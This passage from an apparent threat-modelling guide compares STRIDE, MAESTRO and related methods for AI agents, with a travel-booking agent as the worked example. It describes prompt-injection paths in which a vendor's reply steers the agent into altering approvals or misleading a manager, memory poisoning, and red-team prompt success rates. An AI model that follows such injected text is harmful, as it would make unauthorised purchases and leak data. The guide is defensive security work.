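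The limit on the agent's database account proposed earlier blocks this path. The agent can submit requests, but only a manager's login can approve them, so step 3 fails regardless of what the model has read. A filter on the vendor's reply would only make step 2 less likely.

The new rule is not enough if the agent can edit a request after the manager has approved it, because a hostile reply could make the agent replace a $200 flight with a more expensive one. The agent should not be able to change existing requests, and the booking service should compare the traveller, vendor and total price with the approved ones.

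Schneider recommends asking, for each control, what happens if an attacker knows about it and adapts. Here, the vendor could write text that leads the agent to describe an expensive ticket to the manager as the cheapest available, and she would approve it with her own login. To prevent this, the approval screen should show the traveller, dates, vendor and total price directly from the quote, along with the competing offers.

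She may also approve requests without reading them. Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny automatically if people approve more than 95% of an agent's requests. That threshold may not suit travel, where most requests are probably legitimate and even a careful manager might approve 97% of them. It would be better to occasionally send her a request with an obvious mistake and see whether she rejects it.

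### Three findings that describe one flaw

The agent's write access to approvals now appears three times in the team's notes. In the STRIDE pass, the team found it under tampering with the approval database and again under elevation of privilege in the agent. In the MAESTRO pass, they listed it under L4 as an excessive permission, as Bishop Fox does.

The playbook tells teams to remove duplicates, but doesn't explain how to recognise them. One workable rule is to merge two findings if the same repair would remove both. Changing one database account removes all three findings about approvals, so they become one entry with two STRIDE categories and one layer. The agent's access to the policies is also an excessive permission in L4, but it needs a different repair and has a different owner, so it remains a separate entry.

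The threat form in MAESTRO's templates has fields for both methods, so it suits a blended register. It allows several layers but seems to expect a single STRIDE category. A team should enter every category that applies, because each can suggest a different control. For example, the team might check approvals for unauthorised changes to address tampering, and reduce the agent's rights to address elevation of privilege.

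### The threat register

The register below lists nine threats and leaves out those that carry over from the seven-layer analysis of the booking agent, such as stolen vendor keys. The letters stand for STRIDE's categories. The layer is where the company has to change a component. The score is likelihood times impact, each from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means less than once in ten years, and 5 means every month. An impact of 1 means someone loses a few minutes, and 5 means the company pays for many unauthorised trips before anyone notices. The scores are illustrative, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

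| No. | Flaw | STRIDE | Layer | Path | Score | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free text in a vendor's reply reaches the model | T | L3 | Vendor → agent → approvals → purchase | 3 × 5 = 15 | Pass on only fields with a fixed format | Agent's developers |
| 2 | Agent's account can change approvals | T, E | L4 | Same as no. 1 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Let only a manager's login approve trips | Finance |
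| 3 | Manager sees only the agent's description of a trip | T | L5 | Vendor → agent → manager → purchase | 2 × 5 = 10 | Show the quotes directly | Finance |
| 4 | Agent can read and change all travel policies | T, I | L4 | Vendor → agent → policies → higher fares | 3 × 3 = 9 | Give read-only access to the policies it needs; keep the price limit in the booking service | Travel office |
| 5 | Log names the agent but not the employee | R | L5 | Employee → agent → trip she denies requesting | 3 × 3 = 9 | Record the employee's login with each request | Security team |
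| 6 | One person can change the preferred vendors | T | L2 | Insider → vendor list → agent → purchase | 2 × 4 = 8 | Require a second person's approval | Finance |
| 7 | Agent compares fares without fees | None | L3 | Vendor → agent → more expensive ticket | 4 × 2 = 8 | Compare total prices | Agent's developers |
| 8 | A date can have two meanings | None | L7 | Employee → agent → wrong flight | 3 × 2 = 6 | Have the employee confirm the date with the month in words | Agent's developers |
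| 9 | Supplier can replace the model without notice | None | L1 | New model → agent → any path above | 2 × 4 = 8 | Use a fixed version; repeat the tests before changing it | Agent's developers |

The first two threats have the same score because they lie on the same path, so adding their scores would count the same loss twice. Once the company has fixed no. 2 and no. 3, a hostile reply can still steer the agent towards a more expensive flight, but it can't produce an approval. The impact of no. 1 then falls from 5 to about 2, and its score from 15 to 6. The team should rescore the register after each major fix.

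Multiplication can also give very different threats the same score. The insider who changes the vendor list and the vendor who hides part of its price both score 8, although the first is a rare, serious fraud and the second a frequent, small loss. A company that could cope with the small losses but not with a fraud should deal with the insider first.

The playbook's formula for setting priorities takes the cost of the repair into account:

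priority = severity × likelihood × implementation gap / implementation cost

The playbook rates most of these in words, so a team has to choose its own numbers. Suppose the gap is 1 for a control that doesn't exist yet, and the cost ranges from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Changing the agent's database account has a cost of 1, so no. 2 has a priority of 15 × 1 / 1 = 15. Restricting the text in replies has a cost of 3 because each vendor uses its own format, so no. 1 has a priority of 15 × 1 / 3 = 5. The company should start by changing the database account, which also blocks the more direct path to a purchase.

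### Controls, owners and the closing check

The most serious threats need more than one control. Schneider wants at least two independent controls that could prevent each high-priority step of an attack. The playbook calls for at least one control that prevents the threat and one that detects it. On the path from the vendor's reply, the restricted database account and the fixed-format fields each prevent the purchase independently. To detect a failure, the finance department can compare each day's purchases with the approvals in the manager's own login records. Comparing them with the approval database wouldn't help, because a forged approval would look genuine there.

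Somebody also has to check that each control works. For no. 2, a tester can log in with the agent's account and try to approve a trip. The playbook treats a control that nobody can inspect as only planned, unless the vendor or an outside auditor provides evidence. This rule applies to no. 9, because the company can request a fixed version of the model but can't see what the supplier is running.

The owner in the register is responsible for the control. A real register would name a person, since a department can easily leave the job undone. The travel office is not a good owner for no. 6, because the control is meant to restrain the office's own staff. If the company accepts a threat, such as the fees, the playbook requires a named person to be accountable for the remaining risk, preferably someone from the business side. That person's next review is due after a month for a critical risk,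 rising to a year for a low one.

The last step is to check the register against the seven layers and the boundaries in the drawing. Before this check, the register had only the first eight threats, none of them in L1 or L6. The team can explain the gap in L6, because the company has no AI security agents and the register lists access rights under L4, but it can't explain the gap in L1. The team finds the same gap at the boundary with the model supplier, where it had considered the personal data that goes out but not what comes back. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may follow instructions in vendors' replies that the old one ignored, so the team adds this threat as no. 9.

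A layer or boundary can pass this check with only one threat, so the check can miss others. It would have missed the problem with dates if L7 had already contained a threat from another company's agent. The team should therefore also check that the register has an entry for each actor: the honest employee, the attacker on each side of the company's boundary, the vendor's AI and the company's own agent.

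### Other orders of work

Agentic Threat Modeling also recommends STRIDE first and MAESTRO second for a comprehensive assessment of a company's security. But for a first threat model of an agent, it recommends MAESTRO with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language models, and leaves out STRIDE. It doesn't report comparing the different orders, and neither do Bishop Fox or Schneider.

A team that starts with STRIDE reaches the agent late. In the travel company, it would spend almost 14 hours on the drawing before opening Huang's lists. If it then ran out of time, it would have a good account of logins, databases and logs, but might have missed the text in vendors' replies. This order also produces many duplicates, because both passes cover the agent. Before starting, the team can reduce the risk of running out of time by reserving hours for the MAESTRO pass and the paths.

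A second option is to start with the layers and use STRIDE inside each one. The team assigns every component to a layer and asks about all six STRIDE categories for each layer. That gives 7 × 6 = 42 questions, or three and a half hours at the same pace, which is much less work than 167 checks. But each question covers a whole layer, so "Could someone tamper with L2?" covers all the company's records at once. A team could answer yes because of the vendor list and move on without considering approvals. If it asks about each component separately, it loses most of the time saved. Some components also belong to several layers. For example, MAESTRO's templates place an MCP server in L3 for its tool definitions and in L4 for the machine it runs on.

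The playbook's ten-phase process follows nearly the same order but uses STRIDE differently. The team maps components to layers, examines actors, boundaries and valuable data, and then looks for threats in each layer. Once it has found a threat, it records the STRIDE category on a form. This helps the team sort threats but doesn't prompt it to look for more, so a team that wants both benefits has to ask the six STRIDE questions before it fills in the form.

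Working by layer tends to miss what happens between people. The playbook puts human users, vendors' services and other agents together in L7, so the travel company's manager would share a layer with the vendor trying to mislead her, while the screen she uses is in L5. The playbook partly makes up for this by providing seven patterns of cross-layer threats. One of them, which spans L5 and L7, combines overworked reviewers with misplaced human trust and would probably lead the team to no. 3.

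Schneider works through attack scenarios before using MAESTRO. He first divides the system into five zones: input, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents. For each entry point, the team follows a concrete attack through the zones, then turns the most dangerous scenarios into attack trees. It chooses controls and tries to defeat them. Finally, the team applies Willison's check for private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and goes through MAESTRO's seven layers. It also considers four factors from OWASP's guide: unpredictable output, autonomy, agents' identities and communication between agents.

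On the first day, a team working in this order would find the path from a vendor's reply to a purchase, because it would start with that kind of question. The time needed depends on the number of scenarios. If outsiders' or insiders' text can enter the travel system in five places, and the company worries about unauthorised purchases, leaked data and wrong bookings, there are 5 × 3 = 15 scenarios. At half an hour each, they take seven and a half hours, not counting the time to draw attack trees. Schneider suggests that beginners map the zones on the first day, hold one workshop in the first week and draw one attack tree in the first month. He also cites a 2024 study in which practitioners found attack trees with defences intuitive, but that doesn't show that teams who use them find more threats.

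A team that starts with scenarios tends to miss harm that nobody intends. Schneider writes each goal from the point of view of someone who wants to cause harm, and he considers a story without such a person "usually not a threat, just a worry". The employee who types 03/04 doesn't want to cause harm, so her mistake may never become a scenario. The closing MAESTRO check probably wouldn't reveal it either, because the team would already have the vendor's attack to record in L7. The team is more likely to notice that employee names are missing from the log, because the factor of agents' identities leads to the question of whose request the agent is carrying out.

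| Order | Work for the travel company | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, then MAESTRO | 167 checks and 43 entries; about 17 and a half hours | Threats inside the agent and attack paths, if time runs out |
| Layers, with STRIDE inside each | 42 questions; about three and a half hours, or far more if the team asks about each component | Separate components in one layer; misunderstandings between people and agents |
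| Scenarios, then MAESTRO | 15 scenarios; about seven and a half hours, plus attack trees and checks | Honest mistakes; ordinary faults that are not on a path the team imagined |

The times cover only the search for threats, at an assumed five minutes per check and half an hour per scenario. A team that knows the system well will be faster, especially with STRIDE, where one answer often settles many checks. Scenarios depend more on who takes part. Someone from the travel office may know that vendors move costs into fees, which a security specialist might not think of.

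## Criteria for choosing, drawn from the cases

The blended analysis of the travel company takes about 17 and a half hours, while STRIDE alone takes about two for the lookup assistant. To decide how much work a new system deserves, a team can ask six questions before it chooses a method:

1. Would an ordinary program that does the same job raise the same threats?
2. Does text from outsiders reach the model? Vendors' replies, tool descriptions and error messages count, even if the company stores them itself.
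3. Can the system change records or send data out? This includes anything its answers trigger, such as a browser loading an image.
4. Does it keep memory that it reads again in a later session?
5. Do others supply or change its models, its tools or its peers (the agents it deals with)?
6. Does it choose its own steps?

The table gives the answers for each case. Its column on other people's parts covers only tools and peers, not models, because almost every system depends on a model that someone else may replace.

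| System | Same threats as an ordinary program | Outsiders' text | Changes records or sends data | Memory | Tools or peers others can change | Own steps | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup assistant, fixed fields only | Nearly | No | No | No | No | No | STRIDE |
| Lookup assistant with vendors' descriptions | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | STRIDE and paths |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2025 | No | Yes | Sends data, through images | Not in the attack | No | No | STRIDE and paths |
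| Booking agent | No | Yes | Both | Yes | Vendors' services | Yes | MAESTRO on the agent |
| Browser Use | No | Yes | Both | Extracts of pages | No | Yes | MAESTRO on the agent |
| Network monitor | Nearly | As traffic | Only its recording time | Attack history | No | Within narrow limits | Unclear |
| Coding assistant | No | Yes | Both | Not described | Tools | Yes | Blended |
| Agents that pay one another | No | Yes | Both | Varies | Tools and peers | Yes | Blended |
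| Travel agent across the company | No | Yes | Both | Yes | Vendors' services | Yes | Blended |

### From the answers to a method

The last column follows from this rule:

- If an ordinary program would raise the same threats, use STRIDE alone.
- If it wouldn't, but the system works in a fixed order, keeps no memory and uses no tools or peers that others can change, use STRIDE and trace the paths. Each path runs from outsiders' text to a changed record, leaked data or a misleading answer.
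- If the system chooses its own steps, keeps memory or uses tools or peers that others can change, use MAESTRO on the agent, including its search for cross-layer threats.
- If, in addition, the agent can change records that other people or programs rely on, or nobody has a current threat model of the systems around it, use the blended approach.

Nobody has tested this rule. It rests on eight systems, four of them invented as examples and four that researchers actually attacked.

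STRIDE alone is enough for the lookup assistant only when the database enforces each employee's access rights and the screen shows the record beside the answer. Anyone comparing the assistant with a search form also needs to know about prompt injection.

Copilot needs path tracing because its leak ran through components that could each pass a review. Copilot works in a fixed order, so there are only six paths to trace, from three entrances to two exits. The lookup assistant with vendors' descriptions has one entrance and one exit, the employee's screen, so tracing its single path takes minutes.

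An agent that chooses its own steps has too many possible paths for a team to trace them all. Even five tools and up to four calls allow 780 sequences. The team has to select the few worth tracing, and a list of known attacks helps more with that than the names of STRIDE's six categories.

Memory adds paths even when the order is fixed, because it is an exit in one session and an entrance in a later one. Adding memory would raise Copilot's paths from six to (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 12. A team could still trace twelve, but it would have to think of including memory, which Huang's lists don't name. This threshold therefore depends more on Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant's stored summaries than on the quality of MAESTRO's lists.

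MAESTRO is needed when the system relies on tools or peers that others can change, because the threat model can then become wrong even if the company's own system stays the same. Huang's lists prompt the team to consider a genuine server that later becomes malicious, while STRIDE-per-element does not. If only the model can change, fixing its version and repeating the tests is enough, as in the travel company's register.

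The six answers are the same for the booking agent and the company-wide travel agent, but in the larger system a separate booking service relies on approvals that the agent can change. Examining the agent alone would not show this. Bishop Fox recommends MAESTRO alone for the booking agent, but STRIDE also found ordinary threats there, such as a borrowed login. MAESTRO alone is therefore enough only if an existing threat model covers those ordinary threats and the agent can't change approvals.

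*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes MAESTRO as building on STRIDE and other established methods. However, none of Huang's six steps includes a check for STRIDE's categories, so a MAESTRO analysis includes a STRIDE analysis only if the team adds those categories itself.

Even the blended approach leaves gaps when agents interact. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes several additions to MAESTRO's list of threats. One agent may sway another through a confident or emotional tone, without any hidden instruction that a filter could catch. An agent that checks messages from several others on a shared board may mix up their contexts. A safeguard that rewords messages to stop agents from coordinating secretly may also remove context they need. A team whose agents interact with other agents can add these three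 threats to Huang's L7 list.

### The network monitor strains the rule

The network monitor meets two conditions that lead to different methods. False entries in its attack history and a flood of traffic would also harm an ordinary monitoring program, so the rule allows STRIDE alone. But the monitor keeps memory, which calls for MAESTRO.

Neither STRIDE nor MAESTRO would have been enough to show that false entries in the history can overload the whole monitor. Zambare and colleagues discovered this connection only by running the attack. They argue that STRIDE and similar frameworks can't trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. That is a fair criticism of reviewing elements one at a time, but their own MAESTRO model doesn't show the connection either.

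STRIDE with path tracing suits the monitor best, so the rule needs an exception for systems that keep memory. The team should trace the paths through that memory even when an ordinary program would keep the same memory. The choice also depends on what the language model reads. If it gets only speeds and delays, outsiders can't send it text, but if it also reads computer names or message contents, an attacker can put instructions there, and the comparison with an ordinary program no longer holds.

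### Changes that call for a new review

A new review is due when an answer changes or when a new source falls under an existing "yes". For an assistant that already reads email, the answer to the question about outsiders' text is "yes". Connecting a second mailbox doesn't change that answer, but it adds paths an attacker could use.

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new free-text field, mailbox or website | Outsiders can write to the model from another place | The paths from that source |
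| Images or links in answers, or a new tool | Data can leave, or records can change, in another way | The paths to that exit |
| Memory, or a longer storage time | An instruction can outlast the session | The paths into and out of memory |
| A new model, a changed tool description or a new maintainer | The reviewed part is no longer the one in use | The tests and the questions about the supplier |
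| The model takes over a decision from ordinary code | The order of steps is no longer fixed | The choice of method |
| A program acts on the agent's output without a person | An error spreads further before anyone sees it | The choice of method |
| The review date passes | Some changes leave no trace | All six questions |

Most of these changes require repeating only part of the analysis. If the travel company lets its agent read one more vendor's website, it has to trace the paths from that site, which takes a few hours at most, but it doesn't need to repeat the rest of its 167 checks. The person who approves a change should answer the six questions, because several of the changes in the table look trivial. For example, the developer who lets answers include hotel pictures sees that as a cosmetic change.

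### A seventh category or six new definitions

A team that knows STRIDE well may prefer to extend it rather than learn MAESTRO. *ASTRIDE*, from December 2025, adds a seventh category covering four attacks on agents: prompt injection, context poisoning, reasoning subversion and unsafe use of tools. For the booking agent, these attacks add 4 checks to the 66, while Huang's lists add 50 entries.

*ASTRIDE* is also a program. The team submits a picture of its system, such as a data flow diagram. Three vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, each list possible threats. Another language model compares the three lists, resolves conflicts and writes the final threat model with suggested controls.

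The developers trained their models on about 1,200 diagrams that a program had generated along with the threats in each one. They report how closely the models fitted this material and note signs of overfitting, which means that a model has learned its training examples better than the general pattern. In their before-and-after examples, one model found only prompt injection before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools afterwards. All the threats they describe in these examples are specific to agents, so the examples don't show whether the trained models still notice ordinary spoofing or tampering.

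The paper concludes that *ASTRIDE* makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but it doesn't report the share of threats the program identified correctly or missed, or compare the program with MAESTRO or with people. *Beyond the Mandate* considered the program for its own comparison but found no public material with which to reproduce the program's analysis. The seventh category is useful without the program, because anyone can write its four attacks on a card.

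*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but redefines each one. A team using the method maps the data flows, marks the boundaries where a model's unpredictable behaviour matters, and applies the redefined categories at each boundary. It then draws attack trees and chooses controls based on each threat's likelihood times its impact. Mauri and Damiani (2021) used the same name for a different method, which examines machine learning components.

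The new meanings are narrower than the old ones. The right-hand column shows what the travel company could miss if it used only the new ones.

| STRIDE category | New meaning | Example that no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone imitates a trusted model's interface to collect prompts | An employee uses a colleague's login |
| Tampering | Someone poisons the data or the model, which changes its behaviour for good | Someone changes one trip's approval |
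| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output to its source | An employee denies requesting a trip |
| Information disclosure | Someone recovers training data by repeated queries | The agent sends a vendor too much personal data |
| Denial of service | Someone submits inputs that need excessive computing | Someone shuts down the approval database |
| Elevation of privilege | A prompt gets past the model's safety training | The agent's account can change approvals |

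Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each prompt three times. The attacks succeeded in 80% of cases. After the researchers removed formatting codes from retrieved documents and marked emails as data, the success rate fell to 15%.

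Some of the detailed figures don't fit this design. Each kind of attack had 30 runs, so an 85% success rate would mean 25.5 successes. The researchers must have rounded or counted in some other way. More importantly, the test measures two safeguards against prompt injection and doesn't show that the new categories led anyone to a threat, because the researchers already knew about the attack. They acknowledge that a single chatbot in a test environment is a narrow basis and that the risk scores depend on the analyst's judgement.

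*ASTRIDE*'s seventh category could replace MAESTRO for a single agent whose tools all belong to the company, provided the team also traces paths. The coding assistant and the paying agents need more, because none of the category's four attacks would lead a team to examine a tool's maintainer, the monitoring or another company's agent. STRIDE-AI suits a company that trains or adapts its own model and so has to consider poisoned data and attackers recovering its training data. The company should use STRIDE-AI's new meanings alongside the original ones, which would still cover the stolen login.

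### How well people do with STRIDE

Evidence on STRIDE itself comes mostly from students. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 students apply it and examined how many valid threats they found per hour, how many threats they identified incorrectly and how many they missed. They noted that nobody had previously measured how much effort STRIDE takes or how effective it is.

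In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an experiment that had involved 110 students. They gave 45 master's students, nearly all working in pairs, the description of a home monitoring system. Half of the groups used STRIDE-per-element, in which analysts go through the elements of a system. The others used STRIDE-per-interaction, in which analysts go through the exchanges between elements. Precision is the share of a group's listed threats that were correct.

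| Average per team | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hours | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The differences between the two variants in precision and speed were not statistically significant in either experiment. Teams differed far more, finding between zero and ten correct threats in the replication. One team listed 63 wrong threats, and without it, its group's average number of wrong threats falls from 11.3 to about 6.5. Some threats marked wrong may have been real, because Mbaka and Tuma also rejected entries without a proper description.

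The figures provide less evidence about missed threats, which were counted only in the original experiment, where the variants differed significantly. Students in both experiments found fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four categories. Beginners may therefore overlook threats that matter for agents, such as the log that doesn't name the employee (repudiation) and the agent's right to change approvals (elevation of privilege).

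Professionals who know their system will probably do better than students who were new to the method, but there is little evidence about professionals. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies have examined how organisations use threat modelling. An exception is *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study of when to consider risk. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out attacks in more detail. Those who left it until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two groups were equally productive overall.

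No published experiment seems to have given the same system to one team using STRIDE and another using MAESTRO. The closest is the comparison in *Beyond the Mandate*, where STRIDE GPT at least partly covered two thirds of the threats in a MAESTRO catalogue. The input excluded MAESTRO's terms and the catalogue's threat titles. The comparison also left out MAESTRO's official analysis program, because it uses the same framework as the catalogue.

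That was careful, but the test could only show how much of a MAESTRO catalogue STRIDE reproduces. A trial in both directions would also test how much of a STRIDE catalogue MAESTRO reproduces. The baseline also may not have been pure STRIDE. Since version 0.15, *STRIDE GPT* has had a setting for AI agents that looks for patterns inspired by MAESTRO, so the result depends on the version and setting the researchers used.

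*Beyond STRIDE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different methods cover the requirements of the EU's AI Act. STRIDE alone produced 27 design requirements, which covered 24% of the law's technical obligations and none of those on transparency or human oversight. A combination of eight methods produced 103 requirements and covered 98%. STRIDE was never meant to cover fairness or transparency, so the 24% doesn't measure how many attacks it would miss. It does show that a company can't rely on a STRIDE table as proof that it complies with the law.

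Lee and colleagues left MAESTRO out of their combination because it had too few peer-reviewed case studies, and they note that it concentrates on security. Their combination includes STPA, a safety engineering method that looks for harm arising from the way a system is controlled. With it, they found cases in which agents cause harm through fully authorised actions, which STRIDE doesn't detect. The wrong flight date and the two pricing agents that settle on a high price are examples.

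### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scores 16 security frameworks on how well they address threats to multi-agent systems. STRIDE is not among them, and MAESTRO is not scored separately. MAESTRO appears as one part of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a set of five documents, and as the method behind an entry on Cisco's A2A Scanner. The OWASP set ranked first, but the study doesn't show how much MAESTRO contributed to that result.

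Nguyen and colleagues generated the threats by giving a language model 86 chapters of technical description and asking for threats that differ from those to a single AI system. The model produced about 1,700 threats. One certified specialist did the first review, and the researchers grouped the threats into 193 items in nine categories. The model had to explain why each threat was new, which could have led it to exaggerate differences. The researchers describe the threats as plausible attacks that do not necessarily correspond to confirmed weaknesses in any product.

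Each framework received 1 point for an item on which it gives minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific safeguard. The OWASP set's much-quoted 65.3% is the share of items with at least 2 points:

| Score | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 98 | 50.8% |
| 1 | 67 | 34.7% |

So the leading framework has a specific safeguard for about one threat in seven.

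Another claim in the paper's summary is that no framework covers the majority of any category. This can't be true if 2 points count as coverage. A framework that covered at most half of every category could cover at most 96 of the 193 items, but the OWASP set covers 126. The paper's table of the best framework in each category also contradicts the claim. The OWASP set averages 2.16 points for identity and provenance, so it must cover at least (2.16 − 1) / 2 = 58% of that category, because covered items score at most 3 points and the others at most 1.

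The claim could be true if only a score of 3 points counts as coverage. It may also come from misreading a chart that shows the average score of all 16 frameworks in each category. None of those averages reaches 1.6, the level at which the paper says most frameworks would offer meaningful coverage. But the averages describe the field as a whole, and the best framework could score higher.

Threats that arise because agents behave unpredictably have the lowest average, 1.23. This fits the difficulty of tracing paths when an agent chooses its own steps. But the study gives no reason to prefer either MAESTRO or STRIDE over the other.

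### A version for half a day

The per-element pairs in the replication found 2.5 correct threats an hour, so a team working at that speed would find 10 in four hours. At a precision of 0.40, the team would list 25 threats and have to discard 15 as wrong. It therefore makes sense to spend the time on a few serious losses, as the participants in Tuma and colleagues' study did when they considered risk from the start.

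| Minutes | Work |
|---|---|
| 30 | Draw the system and answer the six questions |
| 15 | Name the three worst losses, such as an unauthorised purchase |
| 90 | Trace one path to each loss, starting with something an outsider controls |
| 45 | Make nine STRIDE checks at the trust boundaries, beginning with repudiation and elevation of privilege |
| 15 | Skim MAESTRO's lists for anything the three paths missed |
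| 45 | Give each serious threat a control and an owner, and set the next review date |

Two or three people are enough. In the original experiment, teams of three to five using STRIDE-per-element found 4.35 correct threats per hour, or roughly one per person. The pairs in the replication found 1.25 per person per hour, so the larger teams were no more productive per person. One participant should come from the business side.

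The program *STRIDE GPT* can prepare a first draft of the threat model from a written description alone. For agents, it matches OWASP's ten main risks with STRIDE's categories, looks for features such as memory or outside tools, and describes attacks that pass through several components, which makes it a small blended approach. Someone still has to compare the draft with the system diagram. The release notes for version 0.20 describe a fault that left two of six services out of the analysis of a practice application, although the program listed the run as complete.

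Half a day is not enough for a system that needs the blended approach. In that time the team will have traced three paths, and the travel company alone has fifteen scenarios. If the launch can't wait, the company can limit what the agent can do until the team has finished. The travel company's agent could start without memory or access to approvals, and only suggest flights for employees to book themselves. It would then work much like the lookup assistant with vendors' descriptions, for which STRIDE and a few traced paths are enough.
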